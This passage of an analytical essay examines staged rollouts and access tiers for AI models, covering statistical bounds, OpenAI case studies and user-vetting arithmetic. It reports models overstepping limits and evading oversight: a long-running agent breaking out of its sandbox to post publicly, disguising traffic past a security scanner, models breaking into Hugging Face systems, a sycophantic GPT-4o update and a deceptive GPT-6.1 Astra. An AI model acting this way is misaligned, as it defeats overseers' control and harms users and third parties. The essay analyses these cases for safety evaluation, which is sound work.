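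This growth rate is close to the 3.3 above, but it depends heavily on the initial 80%. To be 95% confident about a period a hundred times longer than the clean record, the company would have to be about 95% sure before it began that the system had no faults, so the record would add almost nothing. Bishop and colleagues think such a belief can be reasonable for a simple safety monitor in a controlled place such as a mine, but generally not for complex systems that depend on machine learning. A language model surely belongs in the second group. In their method, a single accident also erases all the confidence gained.

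They also show that a growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a clean record justifies five times as much further operation, a fleet of constant size that has run for one year can run for another five, but a fleet that grows by the same number of cars every month can run for less than another year and a half.

The rule of three can also be too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that it becomes more pessimistic when people combine several bounds. Suppose a developer checks for 20 kinds of harm and finds none in n uses. Adding the 20 separate bounds gives 60/n, but the bound on the overall rate of harm from these 20 kinds is still 3/n, because none of them was observed.

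### Why a clean stage can mislead

The calculation assumes that no harmful events occurred, that the developer would have detected one, and that the uses were independent. The staged rollout also assumes that the next stage will resemble the previous one.

Imperfect detection is the easiest of these to correct for. If monitoring catches only a share *d* of harmful events, the bound rises to 3/(*d* × n). If it catches one event in ten, 1,000 uses with no detected harm exclude only rates above 3%, and a stage planned for at most 10 expected events might produce 100. The share *d* is hard to know, but a developer can estimate it by planting known bad conversations among the real ones and counting how many the monitors find. Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

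Uses are rarely independent, because the same people come back with similar requests. If ten employees each ask nearly the same question a hundred times, the effective sample size is closer to 10 than to 1,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26% instead of 0.3%. Zhao and colleagues corrected for repeat users by measuring how results varied between groups of people. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compared confidence calculated with and without the assumption of independence. The two were close at first. As clean tests accumulated, confidence approached certainty when independence was assumed, but without that assumption it rose more slowly, peaked, and then fell towards zero. Confidence can fall because a very long clean run may also be a sign that the tests keep repeating the same easy case.

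Early users also differ from later ones. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only to people in a mental health crisis, who account for 2% of public use but 0.02% of use by employees and business customers. The failure rate in the early stages would then be a hundredth of the rate in public use. As Jones and colleagues note, data from a beta test can partly correct for such differences but not for changes over time. Little misuse in the first month is also weak evidence that there will be little later, because attackers who find a way round a model's safeguards have good reason to wait for wide release. Using the method early would give the developer a chance to block it while there are few targets.

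Some harms also take longer to appear than any stage lasts. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a warning, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that, for drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn, the first report of an adverse reaction came a median of four years after launch. Similarly, an attacker may exploit a security hole months after an AI model wrote the faulty code, and a user's unhealthy dependence on a chatbot may also take months to develop. For such harms, n should include only uses old enough for the harm to have appeared.

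Developers often change a model between stages because a stage revealed a flaw. Strictly speaking, the changed model is a new one and n goes back to zero. The fix may not make the model safer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that some updates reduce reliability even when the overall trend is upward. Bishop and colleagues would let a developer keep the old evidence if it can show convincingly that the change did no harm.

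Evidence from an old setting may be worth less than it seems, even when the new setting is easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to a setting where difficult situations are rarer. With 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, conservative confidence in the vehicle was 84%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raised it only to about 90%.

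### The time between stages

A popular model can collect enough uses for the rule of three within hours. If the public makes a billion requests a day, a release that handles 1% of them gets 3 million uses in about seven hours. The interval between stages has to be longer because people need time to notice and report harm, and the developer needs time to investigate, fix the flaw and test the fix. Usage also varies with the time of day and the season. Google notes that some defects appear only under heavy load, so a canary at a quiet hour would miss them.

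Every extra day of a staged rollout costs money and gives competitors time. *SQR* (2018), which describes product experiments at LinkedIn, reports that experiments in 2015 were enlarged four times on average, with most of these stages lasting about six days. It argues that halving the length of experiments would double the number of new things the company could try. Speed is a sensible aim for changes to a website, where a slow rollout mostly delays improvements. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that developers of general-purpose AI may respond to competition by cutting corners on safety evaluation, and the waiting time is easy to shorten because nothing visible happens during it.

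A developer can resist some of this pressure by setting minimum intervals between stages in advance and giving the veto to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. The 12 enlargements derived above take 24 weeks with two weeks between stages, but only 24 days with two days between them. On the shorter schedule, everyone would have the model before a harm that takes a month to appear could be detected.

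## What staged rollouts of AI models have caught and missed

Much of the public record on staged rollouts of AI models comes from OpenAI, largely from its own write-ups. These cover only failures that the company noticed and published, so they are better evidence of how a rollout can go wrong than of how often it does.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, a language model whose output many readers could mistake for real news. It released the larger ones over the next nine months. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped the delay would leave time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

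At each stage OpenAI released a larger model to the same group of users. The four versions had 124 million parameters (February), 355 million (May), 774 million (August) and 1.5 billion (November). Anyone could download each version from the day it appeared, so OpenAI could not roll back a release and could only decide whether to publish the next size.

Between stages, OpenAI shared the unreleased full-size model with four research groups. One of them, at Cornell University, studied whether people believe machine-written text. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and said that results like this made it more cautious. In November it reported credibility scores for three of the model's sizes, which were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. The largest model scored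 only 0.19 higher than the one before it, and OpenAI took this as a reason to release it. Comparing a model with the previous release is sensible when that release can't be undone, but a developer who always does this can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

During GPT-2's staged release, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's output, although it had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in a hundred came from GPT-2, then among 10,000 posts it would flag 95 written by GPT-2 and 495 written by people.

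OpenAI said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not know of every threat. Misuse could have gone unnoticed because nobody could monitor the downloaded copies.

People disagreed at the time about whether the delay had achieved anything. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual process but doubted that it deserved so much fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that researchers would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was setting one.

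Clark's defence is more convincing than the claim that the delay kept others from getting the technology. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version over five times the size of OpenAI's largest. Other developers released larger models before November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, mainly to provide a complete test case. The Allen Institute followed OpenAI's example by staging the release of its own model, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, adopted a similar approach.

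A developer that plans to publish a model's weights eventually can also lose control of the timing. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI had far more control over GPT-4o, the hosted model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. It could change the model for everyone within a day, and did so on April 24 and 25. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

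The update had passed every formal check. OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behavior looked good, and its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of ordinary users the new version while others kept the old one, and those who got the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Managers gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague concerns and released the update.

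The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault. OpenAI thinks the update became sycophantic partly because its training rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI then used thumbs-up ratings, among other measures of user preference, to judge the model in the A/B test. Flattering answers therefore counted in the model's favour in both training and testing. Including many more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result. Testers would probably have learned more from a few dozen conversations in which they described reckless plans and checked whether the model approved.

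Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes another explanation from Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI. He said the update went out with a system message, the developer's standing instructions to the model, that had unintended effects. The two explanations are compatible, and OpenAI's first repair was to change those instructions.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the rollout |
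| Friday, April 25 | Completed it |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the behavior was unacceptable, and changed the standing instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI responded quickly, but everyone already had the new version by the time it began its two days of close monitoring. If it had paused at 5% of users for those two days, the other 95% might never have received the flattering model. That assumes the 5% would have complained as the full user base did, which is uncertain because users in the earlier trial had mostly expressed approval.

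OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat faults such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for some launches, in which volunteers would give direct opinions beforehand. The promise to act on impressions addresses the actual mistake, but it will be hard to keep, because a company that stopped for every tester's unease would rarely launch anything. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI research, points out that odd models are common during development, that it is hard to say what is off about them, and that there were something like hundreds of other signals to check.

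### The long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small internal trial in 2026 that caught what the tests had missed. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced in May that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. The company gave a limited number of employees access to the model and monitored its use.

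Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but the new model often kept looking for a way around it. In one task, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's rules called for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, and then posted its work publicly. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was sending and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner.

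The number of users or sessions is a poor measure of exposure to a long-running agent, because a persistent model can make many attempts to get round a restriction in one session. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of working. A model that gives up after three attempts succeeds in 1.5% of sessions, and one that makes 300 attempts succeeds in 78%. Ten sessions with the second model would then produce about as many successes as 500 with the first. Persistence also makes a small trial informative, because a few employees can generate a great many attempts.

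OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on the incidents. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, which a short test could not have shown, and trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together have a result nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

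To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it did no damage because it timed out. Engineers using ISO 26262 grade severity by the harm a failure could do in the given situation, so they would not have taken the lucky timeout into account. The replayed tasks also resembled those that had prompted the new safeguards, so the test was probably easier than new work would be.

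OpenAI restored limited access, and on July 20 it said that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. But it could not undo the public post. Staff closed the submission quickly, but some contestants had already seen it, and six successive world-record entries cited its method. One came from a rival developer's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an evaluation company was testing on the contest. The method was a harmless way to train a small model faster. If the agent had posted confidential code instead, some contestants would still have seen it before staff closed the submission. A small trial limits how many agents can take such an action, but not how far the result spreads.

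### A test that reached another company

In the same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to have no internet access. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), summarises OpenAI's account. The models broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of this. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet. On July 4 the service became unstable and stopped, and the next day OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident.

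A developer who counted only customers and employees would have put this model's exposure at close to zero. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. The company says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused on the work it considered riskiest, which was employees' use of its strongest models and those models' main training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

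OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Another reason for the slowdown was Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breakout. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical tier for cyberattacks, and it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

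On September 20 an OpenAI agent in a training exercise used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after about two and a half hours. So about nine-tenths of the time in which the agent could have done more harm came after the alarm. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a likely breach of a critical security boundary within 30 minutes. If this incident counted as a likely breach, staff missed that target by about two hours. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated.

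### GPT-6.1 Astra and who holds the gate

On September 28, during that suspension, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch to the public in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back with them, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

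By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model it had expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The fault may be closely related to that improvement, since a model that gets more done alone has more chances to exceed its instructions. OpenAI also announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

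GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, had passed the same gate despite similar problems. On the day OpenAI shelved its successor, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. But it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

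Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites these findings and agrees with OpenAI's decision, but objects that a private company made it alone. A competitor under more pressure might decide differently, and outsiders have to trust OpenAI to fix the faults, since it plans to build later versions on the same base model. The gate therefore kept only one version from the public, while work on the underlying model continued inside the company.

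*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested that a neutral board, rather than the developer, choose who gets early access in a staged release. The board could pick a wider range of testers than the developer would, and testers would not have to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Governments have also intervened informally. For example, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026). Neither a neutral board nor a government request would have prevented the breakout in July, because it happened during a test.

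### What a small trial can expose

OpenAI tried both the GPT-4o update and the long-running model on a small group first, but only the trial of the long-running model exposed the problem. The difference was in how easy the failures were to recognise, not in the size of the group. Anyone who reads the record can tell that something went wrong when an agent told to post only on Slack posts on GitHub, whereas a flattered user is pleased and sees nothing wrong. Small-scale use is good at exposing failures that happen fairly often in realistic work and that people can recognise.

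The internal trial also benefited from the long-running model saying plainly that it was evading the scanner, which future models may not do. OpenAI now tests how easy its models are to monitor, and regards a model that writes out its bad intentions while reasoning as safer in this respect than one that doesn't. OpenAI said it had found GPT-6.1 Astra to be more deceptive, and a model like that could go through the same kind of trial and leave much less evidence of misbehavior.

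Employees also use a model differently from the public, and have little reason to try to make a weapon with it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. GPT-6.1 Astra would have come only a month or two after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a new version can replace the old one before anyone has measured effects that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence.

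### Whether internal use is low exposure

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three phases, with a safety review before each move to the next. 日本時事新聞 summarises the controls in each phase.

| Phase | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Closed environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
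| Internal use | The internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and its infrastructure | Training and tests for good behavior, filters against misuse, and monitoring of every run |
| Public release | A much wider range of people, tasks and settings | The same training and filters, plus investigations after the fact |

OpenAI calls the move from research to internal use a large change in risk. An agent that can edit the company's source code may do more damage with one employee using it than a chatbot could do with thousands of customers. It could also weaken the systems that OpenAI uses to build and monitor its next model. Staged rollouts usually start with employees because a model's mistakes are expected to matter least there, but that reasoning fits a chatbot that only produces text better than it fits such an agent.

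Even the number of uses can be high. OpenAI mentions a research project in which 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent took 1,000 actions, the total would be ten million, the same as the number of questions from a million customers asking ten each. An employee can check an answer before using it, but nobody could review ten million actions one at a time.

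A company can control a model better when only its employees use it than after public release, when thousands of businesses may depend on it and a sudden stop would hurt them. OpenAI says that it monitors all employee use of its frontier models, and by default a second automated check sends risky-looking actions by its coding agents back to the user. For research, it has built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers didn't include a way to stop it in their programs. If the control fails, the models stop too. However, the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and in September people took hours to give it.

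Internal use exposes a model to few people, but the model may still take many actions and have broad permissions. A developer could limit this too by expanding permissions in stages, for instance by letting an agent read the source code for a few weeks before letting it change anything. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any of OpenAI's tests, and an outside company in its position cannot check whether such limits exist.

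Outside scrutiny has mostly begun later, when a model is nearly ready for release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that independent evaluators have usually tested models through the same kind of external connection that customers use. It proposes giving them access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, with continuous assessments and a detailed public report at least every quarter. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run that trains a model by trial and reward, which would place the first check before even employees have the model.

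## Access tiers and how users are vetted

A developer that gives everyone the same model has to choose one set of refusals for all users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code, which could come in the same words from a programmer who wants to fix them or a thief who wants to exploit them. Many security workers were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). With access tiers, users who pass a check get abilities that the developer withholds from everyone else.

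### From application to removal

Vetting usually begins with the developer checking an applicant's identity documents, much as a bank does before opening an account, to confirm that the applicant is a real, traceable person. This makes misuse riskier for applicants and makes it harder for them to return after a ban, but it reveals nothing about their intentions.

The developer also needs evidence that the applicant's work requires the ability, such as an employer, a record of reported software flaws or a contract to test a client's systems. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a user's tier depends on identity, intended use, the user's own security and how much the user's work protects other people. A company whose software runs on a million machines therefore ranks above an equally honest hobbyist. Applicants may also have to sign a legal statement about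 how they will use the model.

Approved users then get a model that refuses less. With a hosted model, a separate filter can block requests, and the model itself is trained to decline some of those that get through. The developer can switch off the filter for one account, but to change the trained refusals it has to train another version of the model. OpenAI removes the filter from its general model for one tier and trains a specialised model for a higher tier.

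Someone who can't pass the check may try to take over the account of someone who did, so approved users have to protect their accounts better than ordinary customers do. OpenAI has required individual users to have hardware security keys since September 2026. The key is a small device that responds only to the genuine website, so a user who lands on a fake login page can't give away a password or code that would be enough to log in.

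After admitting users, the developer monitors what they do. If something looks wrong, it can respond without banning the user. OpenAI lists smaller quotas, a new identity check at login, stricter blocking and a move to a lower tier. A tier can also be more restrictive than the default. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set stricter refusals for users it had flagged as potentially high risk (*Safety overview*, 2026).

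### OpenAI's cyber programme

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a pilot in February 2026, then changed it every month or two. In August, the company reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak.

| Month in 2026 | What OpenAI added | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex | Individuals after an automated identity check; a few organisations for more permissive models |
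| April | Further tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers in the highest tiers |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a preview | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June | An improved GPT-5.5-Cyber | About 30 partners |
| August | Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved individuals and organisations |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers, with the rest of that tier to follow within weeks |

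The April model could examine compiled software, the form in which programs are sold, without the source code. This ability helps analysts find out what a suspicious file does, but also helps attackers look for flaws in commercial products.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) uses sample answers to show how the access levels differed. The first request was for working code to exploit a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 refused and offered a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. For a user with trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but would not help run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to run the exploit against a live website, tried it on the test server, and retrieved details of that machine.

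Nothing in the published request showed that the user owned the website. A model generally can't determine from the target whether a break-in is authorised, so the safety of that answer depended on whether OpenAI had properly checked the user and limited what the user was approved to do.

The February rules prohibited all users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and carrying out destructive or unauthorised testing. In May OpenAI said that its safeguards still stopped trusted users from stealing credentials, hiding inside a system or attacking third parties. But in August OpenAI showed GPT-5.6-Cyber answering a request that GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused, for a complete tool that gets round the password store on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Cookies can let whoever holds them into the owner's accounts. Credential theft is still against the rules, but a rule about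 the user's purpose is much harder to enforce than a block on writing the code.

The two August tiers correspond to the two places where a model can refuse. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, and removes the filter from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red is for simulated attacks and exploit development, and also gives access to the specialised models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version carried out a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights.

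| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filter made almost no difference here, because the model's training still led it to refuse. OpenAI chose requests that Blue isn't meant to allow, so the refusals don't show that Blue is useless. But they do mean that the step from Blue to Red is far larger than the step from the public model to Blue, so the strictest vetting should be between Blue and Red.

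The number of people in the programme is unclear. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said in April that the company was scaling up to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but this is a goal, not a count of those admitted. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up, eight of them banks or investment firms. The figure of about 30 partners for the June model comes from the security news site CyberMaterial.

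### GPT-6 Cyber

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which is built on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rates both models Critical for cyberattacks, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber had been rated High. Anyone can use Astra with its refusals in place, but *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a handful of approved customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first.

The difference in ability between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra, the public model, is fairly small. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, a version of Astra with fewer refusals scored 42.4%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%, according to a summary on a Korean developer forum, *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found the two newer models broadly comparable,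 except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. The vetting therefore depends on Astra's refusals, because an attacker who found a reliable way round them would get most of what the vetted customers have without applying.

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the system that runs many of the world's servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. An attacker who already has an ordinary account on a Linux machine can use these exploits to take full control of it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has fixed many of the browser flaws. Someone who had found the same flaws and kept them secret could have exploited them until somebody else noticed.

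Vetting users does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised. It tested this by giving the model a hard task alongside forbidden services that were easy to break into. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Adding the instructions brought the observed rate to zero. Astra had no violations even without them, so the specialised training may have made GPT-6 Cyber slightly less restrained. Riley also reports that OpenAI was opening the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer at the same time, so more people were getting the model that attacked forbidden services more often in this test.

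API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from networks the customer has listed in advance, so a stolen access key doesn't work from anywhere else. Customers whose prompts OpenAI normally wouldn't retain must turn on Private Safety Processing. The model costs $20 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $100 per million of output, twice as much as Astra.

### A screening example

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a tier and 100 of them are malicious. The developer's check stops 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 10% of the honest ones.

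| | Applicants | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 89,910 | 9,990 |

The check reduces the share of attackers from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 18,000 users. But because honest applicants far outnumber attackers, it also turns away about 105 honest people for each attacker it stops. It is better than admitting everyone only if the average attacker it stops would have done more than 105 times as much damage as the average honest person it refuses would have prevented. This may well be true for a tool that writes exploits, but it almost certainly isn't for one that explains how to configure a firewall.

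That comparison treats all attackers alike. Professionals are more likely than amateurs to pass vetting, so stopping 95% of attackers could prevent much less than 95% of the damage.

A second check for a more powerful tier helps less than one might expect, because attackers are more likely than honest users to apply for that tier. Suppose that 2,000 of the honest users and all five attackers apply. If the check stops four of the five attackers and refuses 20% of the honest applicants, the higher tier has one attacker among 1,601 users. That is 11 times the share in the lower tier and not much lower than the share among the original applicants. Developers should therefore monitor the highest tier more closely than the others, even though its users have passed the most checks.

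The developer could make the check stricter, but at some point most of the extra people refused would be honest applicants with unusual careers. Asking for better evidence is more useful, such as a record of flaws that the applicant reported and a software company then fixed. Such a record takes years to build and is hard to fake.

### Stolen accounts, insiders and users who turn

Attackers can also get access by stealing accounts. If thieves take over one account in 10,000 each year, they will get about nine of the 89,915 accounts in the example, more than the five attackers who got through the check. Past a certain point, a developer gains more by protecting accounts than by questioning applicants further.

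Hardware keys prevent most credential theft through fake login pages, but they do not help if malware on a user's computer takes over a session after login. The list of approved networks helps against an attacker with a stolen access key, unless the attacker is already inside the customer's network. OpenAI says it compares users' activity with intelligence about known attackers to find compromised accounts. A sudden change in an account's usual work might also reveal a compromise, for instance if an account that has reviewed one company's code for months starts scanning hospital networks.

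An insider can pass checks on identity, employer and network. When a developer approves an organisation, it often relies on that organisation to decide which employees get access. OpenAI let organisations confirm that their own login systems resist phishing, instead of enrolling each employee in OpenAI's account-security scheme. This is practical for a bank with hundreds of security staff, but the developer then knows much less about each user. The developer could sensibly require the organisation to name each user and remove those who leave. The developer's own employees are insiders too, and some can access the model without going through any tier. OpenAI's April plan includes closer monitoring of staff with privileged access.

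Vetting also misses users who are honest on the day of the check but become dishonest later, perhaps because they get into debt, quarrel with an employer or come under pressure from a government. The formula for hidden faults in cars, σ × T, gives a rough estimate of how many such users are in the programme at any time. If one user in 10,000 becomes dishonest each year, σ is about nine a year in the example. If the developer takes six months on average to notice (T), there will be between four and five such users. If it takes a week, there will be about 0.2. Renewing identity checks every year would hardly help, since the person's name and employer may not have changed, so the main protection is monitoring what users do.

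A user who loses access keeps any exploits they have already saved. The developer can limit the damage by warning the makers of the affected software, but only if it has kept the user's prompts and the model's answers. Many security teams would prefer that it not keep them.

### Biology, where few people need access

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, described a special access programme for life science research. Vetted customers in fields such as biodefence could get detailed answers to questions relevant to both medicine and weapons, but the model still blocked requests aimed at making a weapon. Later models have continued to need the ordinary safeguards, and OpenAI treats all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High capability in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity.

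Far fewer people work with dangerous pathogens than write or defend software, so the same check is much less likely to let a malicious applicant through. Suppose 300 laboratories apply, with the same share of malicious applicants as before. The expected number of malicious applicants is 0.3, and the expected number admitted is 0.015, so the chance that at least one gets in is about 1.5%, compared with over 99% in the cyber example. The check would wrongly refuse about 30 laboratories.

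A small programme can also vet each applicant more thoroughly. At two hours per application, one reviewer can process 300 applications in less than four months. The 100,000 applications in the cyber example would take 100 reviewers a full year, which is why OpenAI wants to automate cyber vetting. Reviewers with 300 cases can phone the head of a laboratory, ask about its biosafety committee and re-examine every refusal.

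However, the number of attackers falls less than it appears to. Each laboratory may have dozens of staff, and some of the people best able to misuse a model already work in the profession. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins, who died before any trial, would have passed a check of his identity and employment.

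The harm from one mistake is also much greater in biology. If an engineered epidemic could kill millions of people, even a 1.5% chance of admitting someone who wants to start one is alarming. This is a good reason to block weapon-making requests even from approved biologists, while letting approved security researchers get working exploits. A security researcher often has to break into a system to prove that a flaw is real, but a vaccine researcher seldom needs instructions for making a virus spread better. Software companies can also send out a fix within days of learning about a flaw, which nobody can do for an epidemic.

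### Should access follow trust?

OpenAI argues that a model's risk depends not only on its capability but also on who is using it and how much of their activity the developer can see. Its ratings support this. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber are both in the High tier, yet Sol completes 1.5% of the advanced requests and Cyber completes 95%. A policy based only on capability tiers would have to either withhold both models from the public or release both.

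OpenAI also expects attackers to get similar abilities soon, whether from competitors or from open-weight models. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which it published in October, describes the present as a limited period in which defenders can prepare. If that is right, withholding a model from everyone would waste this period because defenders couldn't use the model either, while releasing it to everyone would give attackers those abilities immediately. OpenAI's April plan also rejected limiting such models to a very small number of approved partners. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to such a group, but as the initial stage of a rollout rather than a permanent limit.

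I find this argument stronger for Daybreak Blue than for Red.

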